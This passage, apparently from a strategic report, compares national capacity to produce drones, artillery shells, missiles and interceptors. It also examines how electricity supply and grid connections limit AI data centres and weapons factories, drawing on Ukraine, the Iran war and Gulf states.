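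They also estimate what the world could produce by the end of 2030 if such a surge began at the end of 2027. They think 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable and 300 to 500 million is ambitious but possible. A billion "still looks hard", mainly because of propellers and perhaps chips. They assume people run the expansion without help from superintelligent AI.

Feldmann and Keselman estimate what a government could get from existing factories if it made drones a national priority and kept the design very simple, while Denain and Rivière project from how fast industries have grown. But the gap between 16 million and a billion drones in about a year is too wide for that difference to explain, and nobody has shown how China would supply the missing items. Even a tenth of the billion would be 100 million drones a year, ten times Ukraine's highest claim, so China's lead in this class of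 weapon doesn't depend on the full estimate.

Feldmann and Keselman propose a US production line for a million drones a year within 12 months, 10 million in the third year and 100 million by the fifth. After the first year, output would have to grow by a factor of about 3.2 each year. Denain and Rivière's historical cases suggest this is possible in a major war. During the Second World War, American fighter production grew by a factor of 2.8 a year and tank production by a factor of 4.5.

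But the proposed budget looks too small. Feldmann and Keselman want Congress to authorise $25 to $30 billion over five years. One year's output of 100 million drones would cost $50 billion at $500 each, the price they give for a cheap quadcopter. The motors alone would cost $12 billion, at four per drone and their estimate of $30 each.

### How many drones each country makes

Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, said in July 2026 that the country makes 10 million drones a year and aims to make 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year*, 2026). Later that month, Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, said he expected Ukraine to make six to seven million small FPV attack drones in 2026, or roughly 500,000 a month (Reuters, *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s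 wartime output*, 2026).

Part of the difference comes from which drones are counted. Ukraine also makes heavy bombers, reconnaissance drones, longer-range attack drones and interceptors, and these could account for the other three to four million. But Zelensky's figure may also refer to capacity rather than actual output. Savchii and colleagues had already put potential output at up to 10 million a year in 2025, if there were enough orders.

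Even the FPV figure is uncertain. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* puts the industry's 2026 FPV capacity at up to five million a year, so a range of five to seven million is safer.

Russia publishes no comparable count. In September 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then Ukraine's defence minister, said Ukraine needed 400,000 unmanned systems a month to compete with Russia. If that was roughly Russia's own output, Russia was making about 4.8 million a year. By Metz's numbers, Ukraine has since passed that rate, but Russia's output has probably grown too.

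| Country | Number of drones | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 10 million a year | All types, perhaps capacity and not output |
| Ukraine | 6–7 million in 2026 | Small FPV attack drones |
| Russia | About 4.8 million a year | Inferred from a Ukrainian target of 2025 |
| United States | Just under 200,000 in total by February 2027 | Orders under the Drone Dominance Program |
| World | 16 million in 2025 | All types, civilian and military |

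The world total of 16 million drones probably misses many military ones. Snake Island Institute estimates that China makes about three quarters of the world's drones, which would be 12 million. That would leave four million for all other countries, but RUSI, a British defence think-tank, cites a projection that Ukraine alone would make 4.5 million in 2025.

### The American programme

The Drone Dominance Program buys cheap one-way attack drones through a series of competitions called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the companies' drones. The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones after the first Gauntlet and planned to buy about 60,000 after the second, in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). To reach a total of just under 200,000 by February, it would have to more than double those orders in five months.

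Quality has improved quickly. Only 24% of the drones in the first Gauntlet flew 10 km, while all 11 models that flew the long-distance test in the second reached 15 km. But the quantities remain small. At Ukraine's rate, producing 200,000 FPV drones would take 12 days. The programme's $1.1 billion budget works out at about $5,500 per drone for 200,000 drones, although some of the money may pay for other things.

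On July 23, 2026, the Pentagon released a revised supply-chain framework that requires military drones to use American-made parts. Reuters judged that the requirement made a surge in production much more difficult. Metz said that going from nothing to 200,000 drones is harder than growing from there, once the country has factories that can supply the parts.

The rule also raises costs. According to DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026), an account of a Financial Times investigation, Chinese components cost about a third as much as Western ones. But delay is probably the bigger problem. If an American firm began a motor plant when the rule came out and took as long as Motor-G did, it would start mass production in early 2028. At 100,000 motors a month, the plant would make enough for 300,000 drones a year. That would be plenty for the present programme, but Feldmann and Keselman's target of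 100 million would require more than 300 such plants.

To shorten the wait, the Pentagon made a conditional commitment in August to lend $820 million to Performance Drone Works, an American drone company. According to Law360's *DOD Pledges $820M Loan For Drone Parts Manufacturing*, the company is to make components in large numbers and supply them to other American manufacturers.

A good reason to accept some delay is that American forces would most need drones in a war with China, when Chinese parts would be unavailable. Shortly before the 2024 American election, China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, and cut off its batteries. Skydio had to ration batteries to its customers, including the US military. A stockpile could help for a while, but at the rates of use in Ukraine it would have to be enormous.

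### What Ukraine's success proves

Ukraine's economy is less than a hundredth the size of the American one, yet Ukraine builds far more small attack drones. For this class of weapon, that is a direct counterexample to the idea that countries with more industry field AI-guided forces sooner and on a larger scale. The comparison is uneven, since Ukraine is fighting for survival and the United States has spent little on such drones. But Ukraine built between 3,000 and 5,000 drones in 2022 and more than 2.2 million in 2024, which shows that a country can reach millions a year without first having a large drone industry.

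Ukraine did this largely by buying parts. In mid-2023 its parliament removed taxes and customs duties on imported drones and finished components, and small workshops assembled the components into drones for whichever brigades would buy them. But manufacturers still paid value-added tax on raw materials such as magnets, so importing a finished motor could be cheaper than making one.

Chinese suppliers accounted for almost 90% of Ukraine's component imports by value at the start of 2024, but only about 38% in the first half of 2025. Most of the rest came from sellers in the European Union. Some of this change reflects a real shift away from Chinese parts. DroneXL (2026) describes F-Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer that relied entirely on Chinese parts in 2023 and made most of its own electronics by 2025. But Ukrainian firms also buy Chinese parts through intermediaries in Poland and elsewhere,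 so customs records may count some Chinese-made goods as European.

Surveys of firms show a more persistent dependence on Chinese parts. Of the 30 manufacturers that Snake Island Institute polled, 29 imported parts from China. In June 2026, company representatives said in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's arms makers reveal the defense sector's most critical shortage* (2026) that Chinese components could still make up to 40% of the total, depending on the firm.

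The share by value also understates the risk, because magnets are a small part of a drone's cost but the motors can't turn without them. In 2024 the Ukrainian company Vyriy tried to build a drone entirely from local parts. It managed this for most parts but still had to buy Chinese magnets and some electronics.

### China's control over both sides

China has tightened its controls on drone exports in stages. In June 2023 it banned exports of long-range drones to Russia and Ukraine. That September it began requiring licences for engines, thermal imagers, radios and other equipment. In September 2024 it restricted flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras, and in April 2025 it added licences for some rare earths and magnets.

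Ukrainian firms reported in early 2024 that some parts had tripled in price, and 40% of those in the institute's poll complained of delays from China. The head of Vyriy said that buying through third countries added only 1 to 2% to prices, and that the delays were a bigger problem. Ukraine's output kept growing throughout, which shows that it could work around partial controls. This is weak evidence of how it would cope with a full embargo, which China has never enforced.

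Russia also depends on China. Ukrainian military intelligence found that 60 to 65% of the components in Russian drones were Chinese, according to Kohanets's *Chinese Components Dominate Russian Drones Used Against Ukraine, Says Intelligence Report*. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think-tank, judges that Russia could not keep up production of its Shahed-type long-range drones without Chinese parts, as Euromaidan Press' *Moscow boasts of domestic drone production* reports.

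But Russia has better access. The founder of the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones was negotiating to buy the whole output of a Chinese factory, about 100,000 motors a month, when Russian buyers bought the factory. Russian buyers also bought production lines from one of Vyriy's suppliers, either to move to Russia or to build there. Vyriy could then order from the supplier with almost no wait, because the supplier's large Russian customer no longer needed it.

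A country needs less industry of its own to build small drones than the strong form of the claim implies, as long as China is willing to sell it parts. It can use Chinese motors and magnets in a war with a neighbour, but it can't count on getting them for a war against China or a country that China has decided to protect.

### The ceiling of November 2026

Ukraine depends on foreign money too. Meduza's *Why Ukraine's defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026) attributes the industry's rapid growth largely to European funding. Factories could make more than the government ordered in 2025, which suggests that funding limited production more than assembly capacity did.

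*Ukraine Is Racing to Keep Its Booming Defense Industry From Stalling* (MacDonald, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that industry officials and analysts now think the expansion has probably reached its limit. More than 1,300 companies share the available funding, so the best ones don't get enough. Workers are scarce, and manufacturers can't safely enlarge factories while Russia bombs them.

The large number of firms was once an advantage because small companies could try new designs quickly. In Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian summary of the article, a former US Navy officer who advised the Ukrainian government on arms production blames the fragmentation partly on procurement, since individual commanders can order their own equipment or accept it as donations.

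The ceiling applies to the arms industry as a whole, and MacDonald's main example is the Neptune cruise missile, which Ukraine can't build on the scale that Russia builds its missiles. Small drones should be less vulnerable to bombing, because manufacturers can spread assembly over many workshops. But drone makers need the same workers and money as the rest of the industry. Some Ukrainian companies are already looking abroad for capital and factory space. Some have based themselves in Estonia and the United States, according to *Ukraine's defense industry has likely hit a ceiling, industry officials tell WSJ* (Vivdych, 2026). Zelensky's target of 20 million drones a year may therefore depend on foreign factories as well as foreign money.

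## Missiles, shells and air-defence interceptors

Ukraine builds millions of attack drones a year, but it can't stop ballistic missiles without American help. Zelensky told President Trump in May 2026 that Ukraine relies "almost exclusively on the United States" for this, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). Ukraine's main defence against these missiles is the American Patriot system, whose newest interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, costs about $3.9 million and takes roughly two years to make.

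### Why output rises slowly

Shells, missiles and interceptors all need explosives or propellants. The United States has a single factory for high explosives, the Holston Army Ammunition Plant. RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War* reports that, more than two weeks into the 2026 war with Iran, Holston had no orders to increase production. Holston and a propellant plant at Radford supply both missile programmes and gun ammunition, so cheap weapons compete with expensive ones for the same materials.

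RUSI's warning about tungsten, a metal that comes mostly from China, is less convincing. It says that replacing the gun ammunition fired in those weeks will take almost four tonnes, which should not be hard to find when the world mines around 80,000 tonnes a year.

Most missiles also need a solid rocket motor. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the number of American makers fell from six to two between 1995 and 2017, although several firms, including Anduril and Ursa Major, have since entered the market. New makers help less if they all depend on the same few suppliers.

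The Patriot's motor shows how narrow such a supply chain can be. Its nozzle needs a lining of heat-resistant rayon. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Critical rayon shortage threatens US Patriot missile production*, a Czech factory makes the thread, the French company ArianeGroup turns it into carbonised fabric, and Park Aerospace in Kansas, the only certified supplier, coats it. When the Pentagon asked for more, ArianeGroup replied that its supply was limited. A new French production line should start in 2028 and an American factory around 2030.

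Missile makers can't try out a new part within a week, as a drone workshop can with a motor. They have to prove that the part works before using it, because a failure could destroy the missile or kill people nearby. Park's chief executive says a company can spend two years on a new material, fail the last test and have to start again.

Government buying habits make this worse. *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, from the Washington think-tank CSIS, explains that the armed services have often cut munitions purchases to pay for ships and aircraft, which are visible and last for 30 years. Suppliers then have little reason to keep spare capacity.

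Steady orders make it easier to replace missiles used in war, as two American cruise missiles show. For a decade, the Air Force has bought nearly 500 air-launched JASSMs a year, while the Pentagon has bought an average of only 86 Tomahawks a year. American forces fired more than 1,000 of each at Iran. In *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, Park expects JASSM stocks to recover within about a year but Tomahawk stocks only in late 2030. Both weapons are complex, so much of the Tomahawk delay comes from past purchasing decisions rather than the technology.

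### Shell production after 2022

Artillery shells are simpler than missiles, and governments have been trying to make more of them since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. American output of the standard Western shell, which is 155 mm wide, was about 14,000 a month at the time of the invasion, and the Army aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025. In June 2025 it was making 40,000 a month, and its armaments chief expected to miss the deadline by only a few months, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025).

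In March 2026 the figure was 36,000. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the plant-by-plant results from a report by the Pentagon's inspector general:

| Plant making metal shell bodies | Planned per month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
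| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |

Army Times (2026) reports that the inspector general calls metal bodies the limiting factor for reaching 100,000. But the plants made about 46,000 bodies a month, more than the number of finished rounds, so a later step or the lag between steps probably limited output too. The Army is adding capacity for the later steps at a new plant in Arkansas, which should fill and pack 50,000 shells a month when fully running, according to the U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*.

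Vandiver (2026) reports that the Army spent $4.5 billion on 155 mm production between February 2022 and September 2025. Output grew about 2.6-fold in four years, a doubling time of roughly three years. World drone output had been doubling about as fast without a wartime surge.

Europe appears to have done better. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, said in August 2025 that Europe's annual capacity would reach about 2 million shells by the end of the year, up from 300,000 before the invasion. The EU had put most of a €500 million subsidy programme into explosives and powder, the main bottlenecks. But these are capacity figures, and the American experience is a good reason not to treat them as output.

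Other gun ammunition has similar problems. *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026) reports that a contractor delivered only 1.5% of the new tank rounds due between 2021 and 2026. Firing more shells also wears out more gun barrels, and the US government has only one plant that makes howitzer barrels. The Army is looking for other manufacturers, according to *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (Peck, 2026).

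### Annual output and plans

| Weapon | Maker | Recent annual output | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 mm shells | United States | 432,000, at the March 2026 rate | 1.2 million |
| 155 mm shells | European Union | Capacity of about 2 million | – |
| Howitzer shells | Russia | About 3.5 million | Unknown |
| PAC-3 MSE (Patriot) interceptors | United States | 600–650 | 2,000 by 2030 |
| THAAD interceptors | United States | 96 | 400 |
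| Tomahawk cruise missiles | United States | Under 200 | More than 1,000 |
| Ballistic missiles | Russia | 840–1,020 | Unknown |

The American THAAD system intercepts ballistic missiles at greater heights than Patriot does. The American plans rely on agreements of up to seven years. In July 2026 the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin, which makes the PAC-3 MSE, a contract worth up to $58.6 billion. But CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* points out that 92% of the interceptors in the 2027 budget request depend on a spending bill that Congress may not pass.

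The figures for Russian production are estimates by Russia's opponents. Estonia's foreign intelligence service put Russian output in 2025 at about 7 million rounds of all kinds, roughly half of them howitzer shells. Even if that estimate is somewhat high, Russia makes more howitzer shells than the United States and the EU together. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in mid-2025 that Russia could make 70 to 85 ballistic missiles a month.

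China doesn't publish its munitions output. The Pentagon's reports on the Chinese military counted about 3,150 missiles in China's Rocket Force in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, which suggests China was adding several hundred a year. These counts are a poor guide to how many missiles its factories could make in a war. Public totals for European interceptors and cruise missiles are also scarce. France and Italy jointly make the Aster 30, an interceptor that can stop some ballistic missiles.

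### What the Iran war used up

The United States and its allies fought Iran for 39 days before a ceasefire in April 2026, and heavy fighting had resumed by July. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026) estimates that the coalition fired at least 1,700 Patriot interceptors in the first five weeks, about three years of production. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that American forces alone used 1,060 to 1,430 of a stock of 2,330.

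About half of new Patriot missiles go to other countries. If the United States receives 325 a year, replacing the missiles it has used would take 3.3 to 4.4 years. If production reaches the planned 2,000 a year and the split stays the same, that would fall to less than 18 months.

Stars and Stripes (2026) reports an estimate that by late July the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of its stock before the Iran war. THAAD interceptors were down from 452 to between 234 and 278. PBS News (2026) reports that a month later officials described the shortage of American interceptors in Europe as "beyond critical".

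These shortages did not stop the United States from fighting. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* found in April that the country had enough munitions for any plausible course of the Iran war, because Iran's attacks had fallen sharply and American aircraft could switch to cheap guided bombs. The risk was in a later war with China, for which stocks were already too small before 2026.

Ukraine faces the same problem when defending against missiles. In one weekend in May, Russia fired 30 ballistic and three hypersonic missiles. Firing two interceptors at each would have taken 66, about five weeks of Lockheed's output. To fire two at every ballistic missile Russia can build, Ukraine would need 1,700 to 2,000 interceptors a year. That is nearly all of the annual output Lockheed hopes to reach by 2030, which would leave few for other buyers.

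### A $35,000 drone and a $3.9 million interceptor

Iran's Shahed is a one-way attack drone that flies slowly over long distances. The United States has copied it, and CSIS puts the price of the American version at $35,000 in one analysis and $55,000 in another. If a Shahed costs $35,000 and a single Patriot interceptor always destroys it, the defender spends 111 times as much as the attacker.

Production rates are just as uneven. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones in the first four days of the war. Firing one Patriot interceptor at each would have used up three years of Patriot production.

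The cheapest defence against an attack drone is a small drone that rams it. The US Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptor drones for less than $10,000 each. If half of them hit, destroying a $35,000 Shahed takes two Merops on average and costs at most $20,000, so the defender spends less than the attacker. The defender keeps this advantage as long as more than about 29% of the interceptors hit (10,000 ÷ 35,000). At a 50% hit rate, the Army's purchase could destroy 6,500 drones for the price of 33 Patriots. Destroying that many with Patriots would take ten years of production, even at one missile per drone.

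Firing Patriots at drones was probably uncommon. CSIS reports that American forces rarely did so, though Gulf states may have in the first days. RUSI mentions as many as eight Patriots fired at a single drone. American forces did use $1 million air-to-air missiles against drones, because they had too few cheap interceptors. Gun rounds were cheaper still. Coalition forces fired about 509,500 of them in the first 16 days for around $25 million, compared with at least $19 billion worth of missile interceptors.

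A defender should also count the value of what it protects. A $3.9 million missile is worth firing to save a THAAD battery's radar, since the United States has received only 13 such radars. A Merops can't stop a ballistic missile, but every drone it destroys leaves a Patriot free for a target that only a Patriot can hit.

With cheap interceptors, most of the defence against drones therefore depends once again on producing drones, which many countries can do. This isn't true of defence against ballistic missiles, for which Park finds no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*.

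### What AI could speed up

There is little public evidence so far that AI has raised the output of shells or interceptors, but recent production failures show where it might help. Lockheed Martin can build only six or seven of the Navy's new hypersonic missiles a year, against a target of 12, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, blamed earlier delays on "missing, inconsistent and unclear work standards". A language model could find contradictions in thousands of pages of instructions, and image-recognition software could help inspectors look for defects.

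AI might also help with planning. GAO's *DOD Munitions* found in November 2026 that the Pentagon has no overall plan linking munitions production to what its forces need, and that it does not regularly reconcile its stock records with those of the services. Software could do much of the reconciling, but no office has the authority to direct the effort, and AI can't provide that authority.

The Army paid $469 million for a highly automated shell plant at Mesquite, but The War Zone reports that it had not made a single usable part by March 2026. The Army had knowingly accepted an unproven process because the equipment was available. The case is a warning about automation, though it is evidence about machinery, not AI. A good simulation might have exposed the problem earlier, but software alone would not have made the machines meet the specification.

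Park expects the JASSMs in the 2027 budget to take 53 months to deliver: six to sign the contract, 36 more until the first delivery and 11 more until the last. If AI cut the contract stage to one month and everything after it by a quarter, the order would still take about 36 months. Faster design would save no time, since the missile already exists. Propellant would still have to cure, and engineers would still have to fire test motors and build new production lines.

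Design could matter more for new weapons, because engineers can avoid scarce parts from the start. The Pentagon signed an agreement in May 2026 for cheap ground-launched cruise missiles and expects Anduril to deliver the first 1,000 in 2027. The first missile from a new Tomahawk order takes 34 months. CSIS attributes the difference to designs and contracts closer to commercial ones, and does not credit AI. But if AI speeds up this kind of design work, it could remove more bottlenecks than by speeding up production of existing missiles.

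### How many countries this excludes

Missile defence excludes far more countries than drone production does. Ukraine meets the requirements for drone production but not for missile defence. Eighteen countries besides the United States use Patriot. Germany and Japan, two of the world's largest manufacturers, are among them, and they too are waiting for American deliveries. Both could probably build much more of their own if they had started years ago. The requirement is therefore mostly a delay for rich industrial countries, but it is much closer to a real barrier for a country without explosives and propellant plants, rocket-motor makers and test ranges.

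More countries can make offensive missiles than interceptors. Iran built a large arsenal under sanctions and fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in four days, nearly as many as the PAC-3 MSE interceptors Lockheed makes in a year. Iran could hurt its enemies and deplete their interceptor stocks, but its missile launches fell by 90% within a week, and Park judges that its attacks did not reduce American and allied operations.

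The United States has a large economy, but this has not guaranteed it a large drone force or a good supply of munitions. A country needs the right plants and a history of steady orders before a war starts.

Cheaper designs could let more countries produce missiles. The Pentagon plans to receive about 10,000 low-cost ground-launched cruise missiles by the start of 2030, and if it succeeds, other countries will probably copy the approach. Ballistic missile defence will take longer to become cheaper. The US Missile Defense Agency wants an interceptor for less than $750,000, but at that price it would still cost as much as 75 Merops.

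## Electricity for computers and factories

Interceptors and shells depend on a few specialised plants, but every factory needs electricity, and so do the computers that run AI. An AI holder may need electricity to run its models in data centres, to make weapons, and to expand its overall industry so that it can keep outproducing a rival. These uses require such different amounts that a country with plenty of electricity for making weapons can still have far too little for AI.

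### How much electricity each country has

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. A power station running continuously at one gigawatt (GW) produces 8.76 TWh a year. The table's 2025 consumption figures for the five largest power systems come from *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026), a report from the energy think tank Ember. These figures are generation plus net imports, which for systems of this size is close to generation alone. The Gulf figures and the forecasts are based on data from the International Energy Agency (IEA), mainly from *Electricity 2026* (2026).

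| | Used in 2025 (TWh) | Change from 2024 (TWh) | Forecast increase by 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,573 | +503 | About 2,600 |
| United States | About 4,500 | +131 | More than 420 |
| European Union | 2,774 | +13.5 | About 300 |
| India | About 2,100 | +49 | More than 570 |
| Russia | About 1,200 | −17 | About 90 |
| Saudi Arabia | About 410 | +15 | About 70 |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | About 180 | +7 | About 30 |

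The UAE total is a rough estimate that assumes the Barakah nuclear plant, which supplies about 24% of the country's electricity, runs at 90% of full power. The IEA leaves out the electricity that power stations use themselves, so its forecasts start from a lower base than Ember's totals.

China's increase in 2025 alone was larger than the United Kingdom's total electricity use that year, 322 TWh. Mercom, an energy news service, reports that China added 311 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind capacity in 2025. The EU added about 80 GW of solar and wind combined.

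China and the United States also differ in what drives growth in their electricity demand. According to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, industry accounted for half of the growth in China's demand over the past five years. In the United States, data centres should account for about half of the growth to 2030.

Growth rates matter most for a country that wants to expand its whole industry. At the rates the IEA forecasts, electricity use would double in about 14 years in China, 30 in the EU and 37 in the United States. A country that wanted to double its industry in five years would have to build power stations much faster than these forecasts imply, make its factories more efficient or take electricity away from other users. Automation might also help countries build power stations faster, but the forecasts don't assume this.

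### A billion drones and one data centre

The batteries for a billion small drones would hold about 0.25 TWh. Making them takes far more electricity than they hold, largely because cell factories have to dry the electrodes in ovens and keep the air in their assembly rooms extremely dry. Suppose a factory uses 50 kWh of electricity for each kWh of cell capacity, a reasonable round number for a large modern plant. Then the total is

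0.25 TWh × 50 = 12.5 TWh.

That is 0.12% of China's annual electricity, or what the country uses in about ten hours. For the United Kingdom it would be 3.9%, or two weeks' use. The figure of 50 would have to exceed 400 before the cells took 1% of China's electricity. Mining and refining the battery materials takes more energy, but tripling the total would still leave China's share below 0.4%.

Making the battery cells for one drone takes 12.5 kWh of electricity. Ukraine's claimed output of 10 million drones a year would therefore need 0.125 TWh, a steady load of about 14 megawatts (MW). Ukraine imports its cells, so it doesn't have to supply this electricity itself. Electricity does not limit the output of small drones in any country that could otherwise build them.

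The same arithmetic works for other products. The values below for metals and chips assume 15 MWh for a tonne of new aluminium, 0.5 MWh for a tonne of steel melted from scrap in an electric furnace, and 1 TWh a year for a large chip factory. These are round engineering figures and real plants vary, but a twofold error would not change the conclusions.

| | Electricity (TWh) | Share of China's use | Share of the UK's use |
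|---|---|---|---|
| Cells for a billion small drones | 12.5 | 0.12% | 3.9% |
| A 1 GW AI data centre, for one year | 8.8 | 0.08% | 2.7% |
| One million tonnes of aluminium | 15 | 0.14% | 4.7% |
| Ten million tonnes of recycled steel | 5 | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| A large chip factory, for one year | 1 | 0.01% | 0.3% |

Weapons use little of these metals compared with civilian industry. If a howitzer shell contains 40 kg of steel, Russia's estimated 3.5 million shells a year need 140,000 tonnes. Melting that much scrap would use 0.07 TWh, about half an hour of Russia's electricity. Forging, machining and making explosives use more, but even ten times as much would be about five hours' worth.

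One large AI data centre, by contrast, uses as much electricity in a year as it takes to make the cells for 700 million drones. The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, reports that the world's data centres used 788 TWh in 2025. The United States accounted for 40% of this, or about 315 TWh, which is 7% of American electricity consumption. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* reports that data centres' worldwide use grew by 130 TWh, or about 20%, in one year. These totals include data centres that have nothing to do with AI.

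An AI holder needs far less electricity if it only wants to run a copied model for its own military staff. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle 2026) gives 15 to 30 kilowatts for a rack of servers that runs trained models and 100 or more for one that trains them. A hundred racks for running models would draw at most 3 MW, plus cooling, which a few large diesel generators could supply. The need for electricity therefore does little to stop models from spreading. It becomes a serious constraint when a holder wants to train the most capable models, or to run millions of copies for research and for managing an economy.

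Some weapons would use a lot of power for a short time. Feldmann and Keselman calculate that defending a 10 km front against a million drones would take about 278 one-megawatt lasers, drawing about 800 MW in total. They assume that the attack lasts an hour, each laser fires once per second, and every shot works. The total energy is only 0.8 gigawatt-hours, less than China uses in three seconds, so the hard part would be getting 800 MW to a battlefield.

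### Why connections run out before power does

A country's annual electricity total is a poor guide to whether a particular factory or data centre can get 1 GW at six o'clock on a winter evening. The electricity has to reach the site through lines, substations and transformers, each of which can carry only so much power.

China already wastes electricity because its grid can't carry all the output of its wind and solar farms, so operators tell some of them to produce less. According to preliminary data in AEA's summary of the IEA report, this loss was above 5% for both wind and solar in 2025. Five per cent would be about 120 TWh, enough to run nearly 14 data centres of 1 GW for a year or to make the cells for almost ten billion drones. But much of this electricity is available in the wrong place or at the wrong time of day.

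In the United States, data centres often wait longer for a grid connection than they take to build. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a RAND working paper (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), reports that developers can build a data centre in three years or less. *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an article by a recent graduate in the student-society *Hamiltonian Journal*, puts the longest waits for a grid connection at seven years. If construction and a seven-year wait began together, a data centre built in three years would stand idle for four, even if the country had electricity to spare.

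New transmission lines can take even longer. Kalra and colleagues describe a 732-mile American line that took over 15 years to get from proposal to groundbreaking, while China built a 1,287-mile line with more than twice the capacity in under three years. The comparison overstates China's advantage because it sets American permitting against Chinese construction and leaves out China's planning time. But the difference is probably still large, since construction of the American line had not started after 15 years.

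The equipment can also run short. Transformers change the high voltage of a transmission line into the lower voltage a factory can use. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build them to order. Only a handful of companies make the biggest gas turbines, so a rush of orders lengthens the wait for a new power station long before gas runs short. A government at war could move a weapons plant to the front of the connection queue, but the plant would still have to wait for its transformer.

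Russia has abundant fuel but can't get enough generating equipment. In October 2025 its energy minister said the country was short of 25 GW of generating capacity, which is as much power as 25 large data centres demand. According to the IEA, he blamed outdated equipment, depleted resources and a lack of imported components because of sanctions. Despite the shortage, Russia still produces more howitzer shells than the United States and the EU.

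Where the grid is crowded, a data centre can accept a connection that lets the grid operator cut its supply at peak times, though Kalra and colleagues note that AI work usually needs constant power. It can also sit next to a power station. China is moving some of its computing to western provinces with spare land and energy, since sending data across the country is easier than sending electricity. Kalra and colleagues report that by mid-2024 the state had put $6.1 billion into eight regional clusters and attracted another $28 billion. They warn that official Chinese figures can exaggerate progress.

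Abu Dhabi is building a $6 billion plant that combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply 1 GW day and night. It could power a 1 GW data centre without a gas turbine. The batteries could supply the full load for 19 hours, which is enough for a night but not for a long spell of bad weather. This design suits a desert state much better than a northern European one.

### The countries that electricity lets in

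Saudi Arabia uses more electricity than the United Kingdom, and the UAE gets 5.6 GW from a single nuclear plant. Either could supply a gigawatt data centre more easily than many countries with larger arms industries. Ukraine has a huge drone industry but too little electricity to keep its cities warm. A ranking of countries by available power would therefore look quite different from a ranking by drone or missile production.

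Cheap energy attracts some industry, above all aluminium smelting, but not motor factories or rocket-propellant plants. The Gulf states import much of their power equipment too. Germany's Siemens Energy is supplying the technology for 3.6 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants in Saudi Arabia, and China's BYD signed a contract to supply 12.5 gigawatt-hours of batteries there. These countries can use their money and solar power to build computing capacity, as long as others sell them the equipment and the chips.

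Gulf states may not control the computing power they host. Amazon and other American companies own some of the largest data centres in the Gulf. Clancy and Naugle compare a country that relies on foreign AI infrastructure to an air force that flies from another country's airfields, because the owner can withdraw access. A host government could seize the data centres in a crisis, but it would need staff who could run them and a source of replacement chips.

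A lack of electricity also keeps some countries that could assemble drones from running large-scale AI. Kenya's peak demand reached 2.4 GW in 2025, so a single gigawatt data centre would use more than 40% as much power as the whole country did at its peak. In Ireland, which is much richer, data centres already accounted for about 22% of metered electricity consumption in 2024. Kenya's electricity supply is too small for large-scale AI, but it could easily power a workshop making small weapons such as drones.

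Countries that import their fuel are also exposed to supply shocks. The war with Iran temporarily removed nearly 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* reports that Bangladesh and Pakistan had to cut electricity use, while average wholesale prices in Japan and the EU rose by more than 30% in the second quarter of 2026. American prices hardly changed. Rich importers could pay more and keep their factories running.

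### Power plants and data centres as targets

An enemy can also destroy a country's electricity supply. In January 2026, after systematic Russian attacks, Ukraine could generate only 11.1 GW against peak winter demand of 18 GW. Imports could add at most 2.1 GW, which Ukraine had to share with Moldova, so it was almost 5 GW short at the peak. The IEA estimates that 8 to 10 million people lost electricity and heating for several days that month.

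Three nuclear plants provide about half of Ukraine's remaining capacity. Russia can take them off the grid without hitting the reactors by damaging a nearby substation or line. Ukraine has responded by spreading out its equipment. One new 200 MW battery system, for example, occupies six sites.

The attacks on the grid evidently did not stop Ukraine from making millions of drones that year. Small workshops need little power and can use generators. A steel mill or an aluminium smelter would be much harder to keep running, so such attacks damage heavy industry more than drone assembly.

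Data centres have become targets too. Clancy and Naugle write that Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE on March 1, 2026, and that debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes caused outages across the region. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication they cite, reported that Amazon had confirmed the damage at all three sites, but Iran's intention is harder to establish. Iran later threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion data centre project in the UAE, but did not do so.

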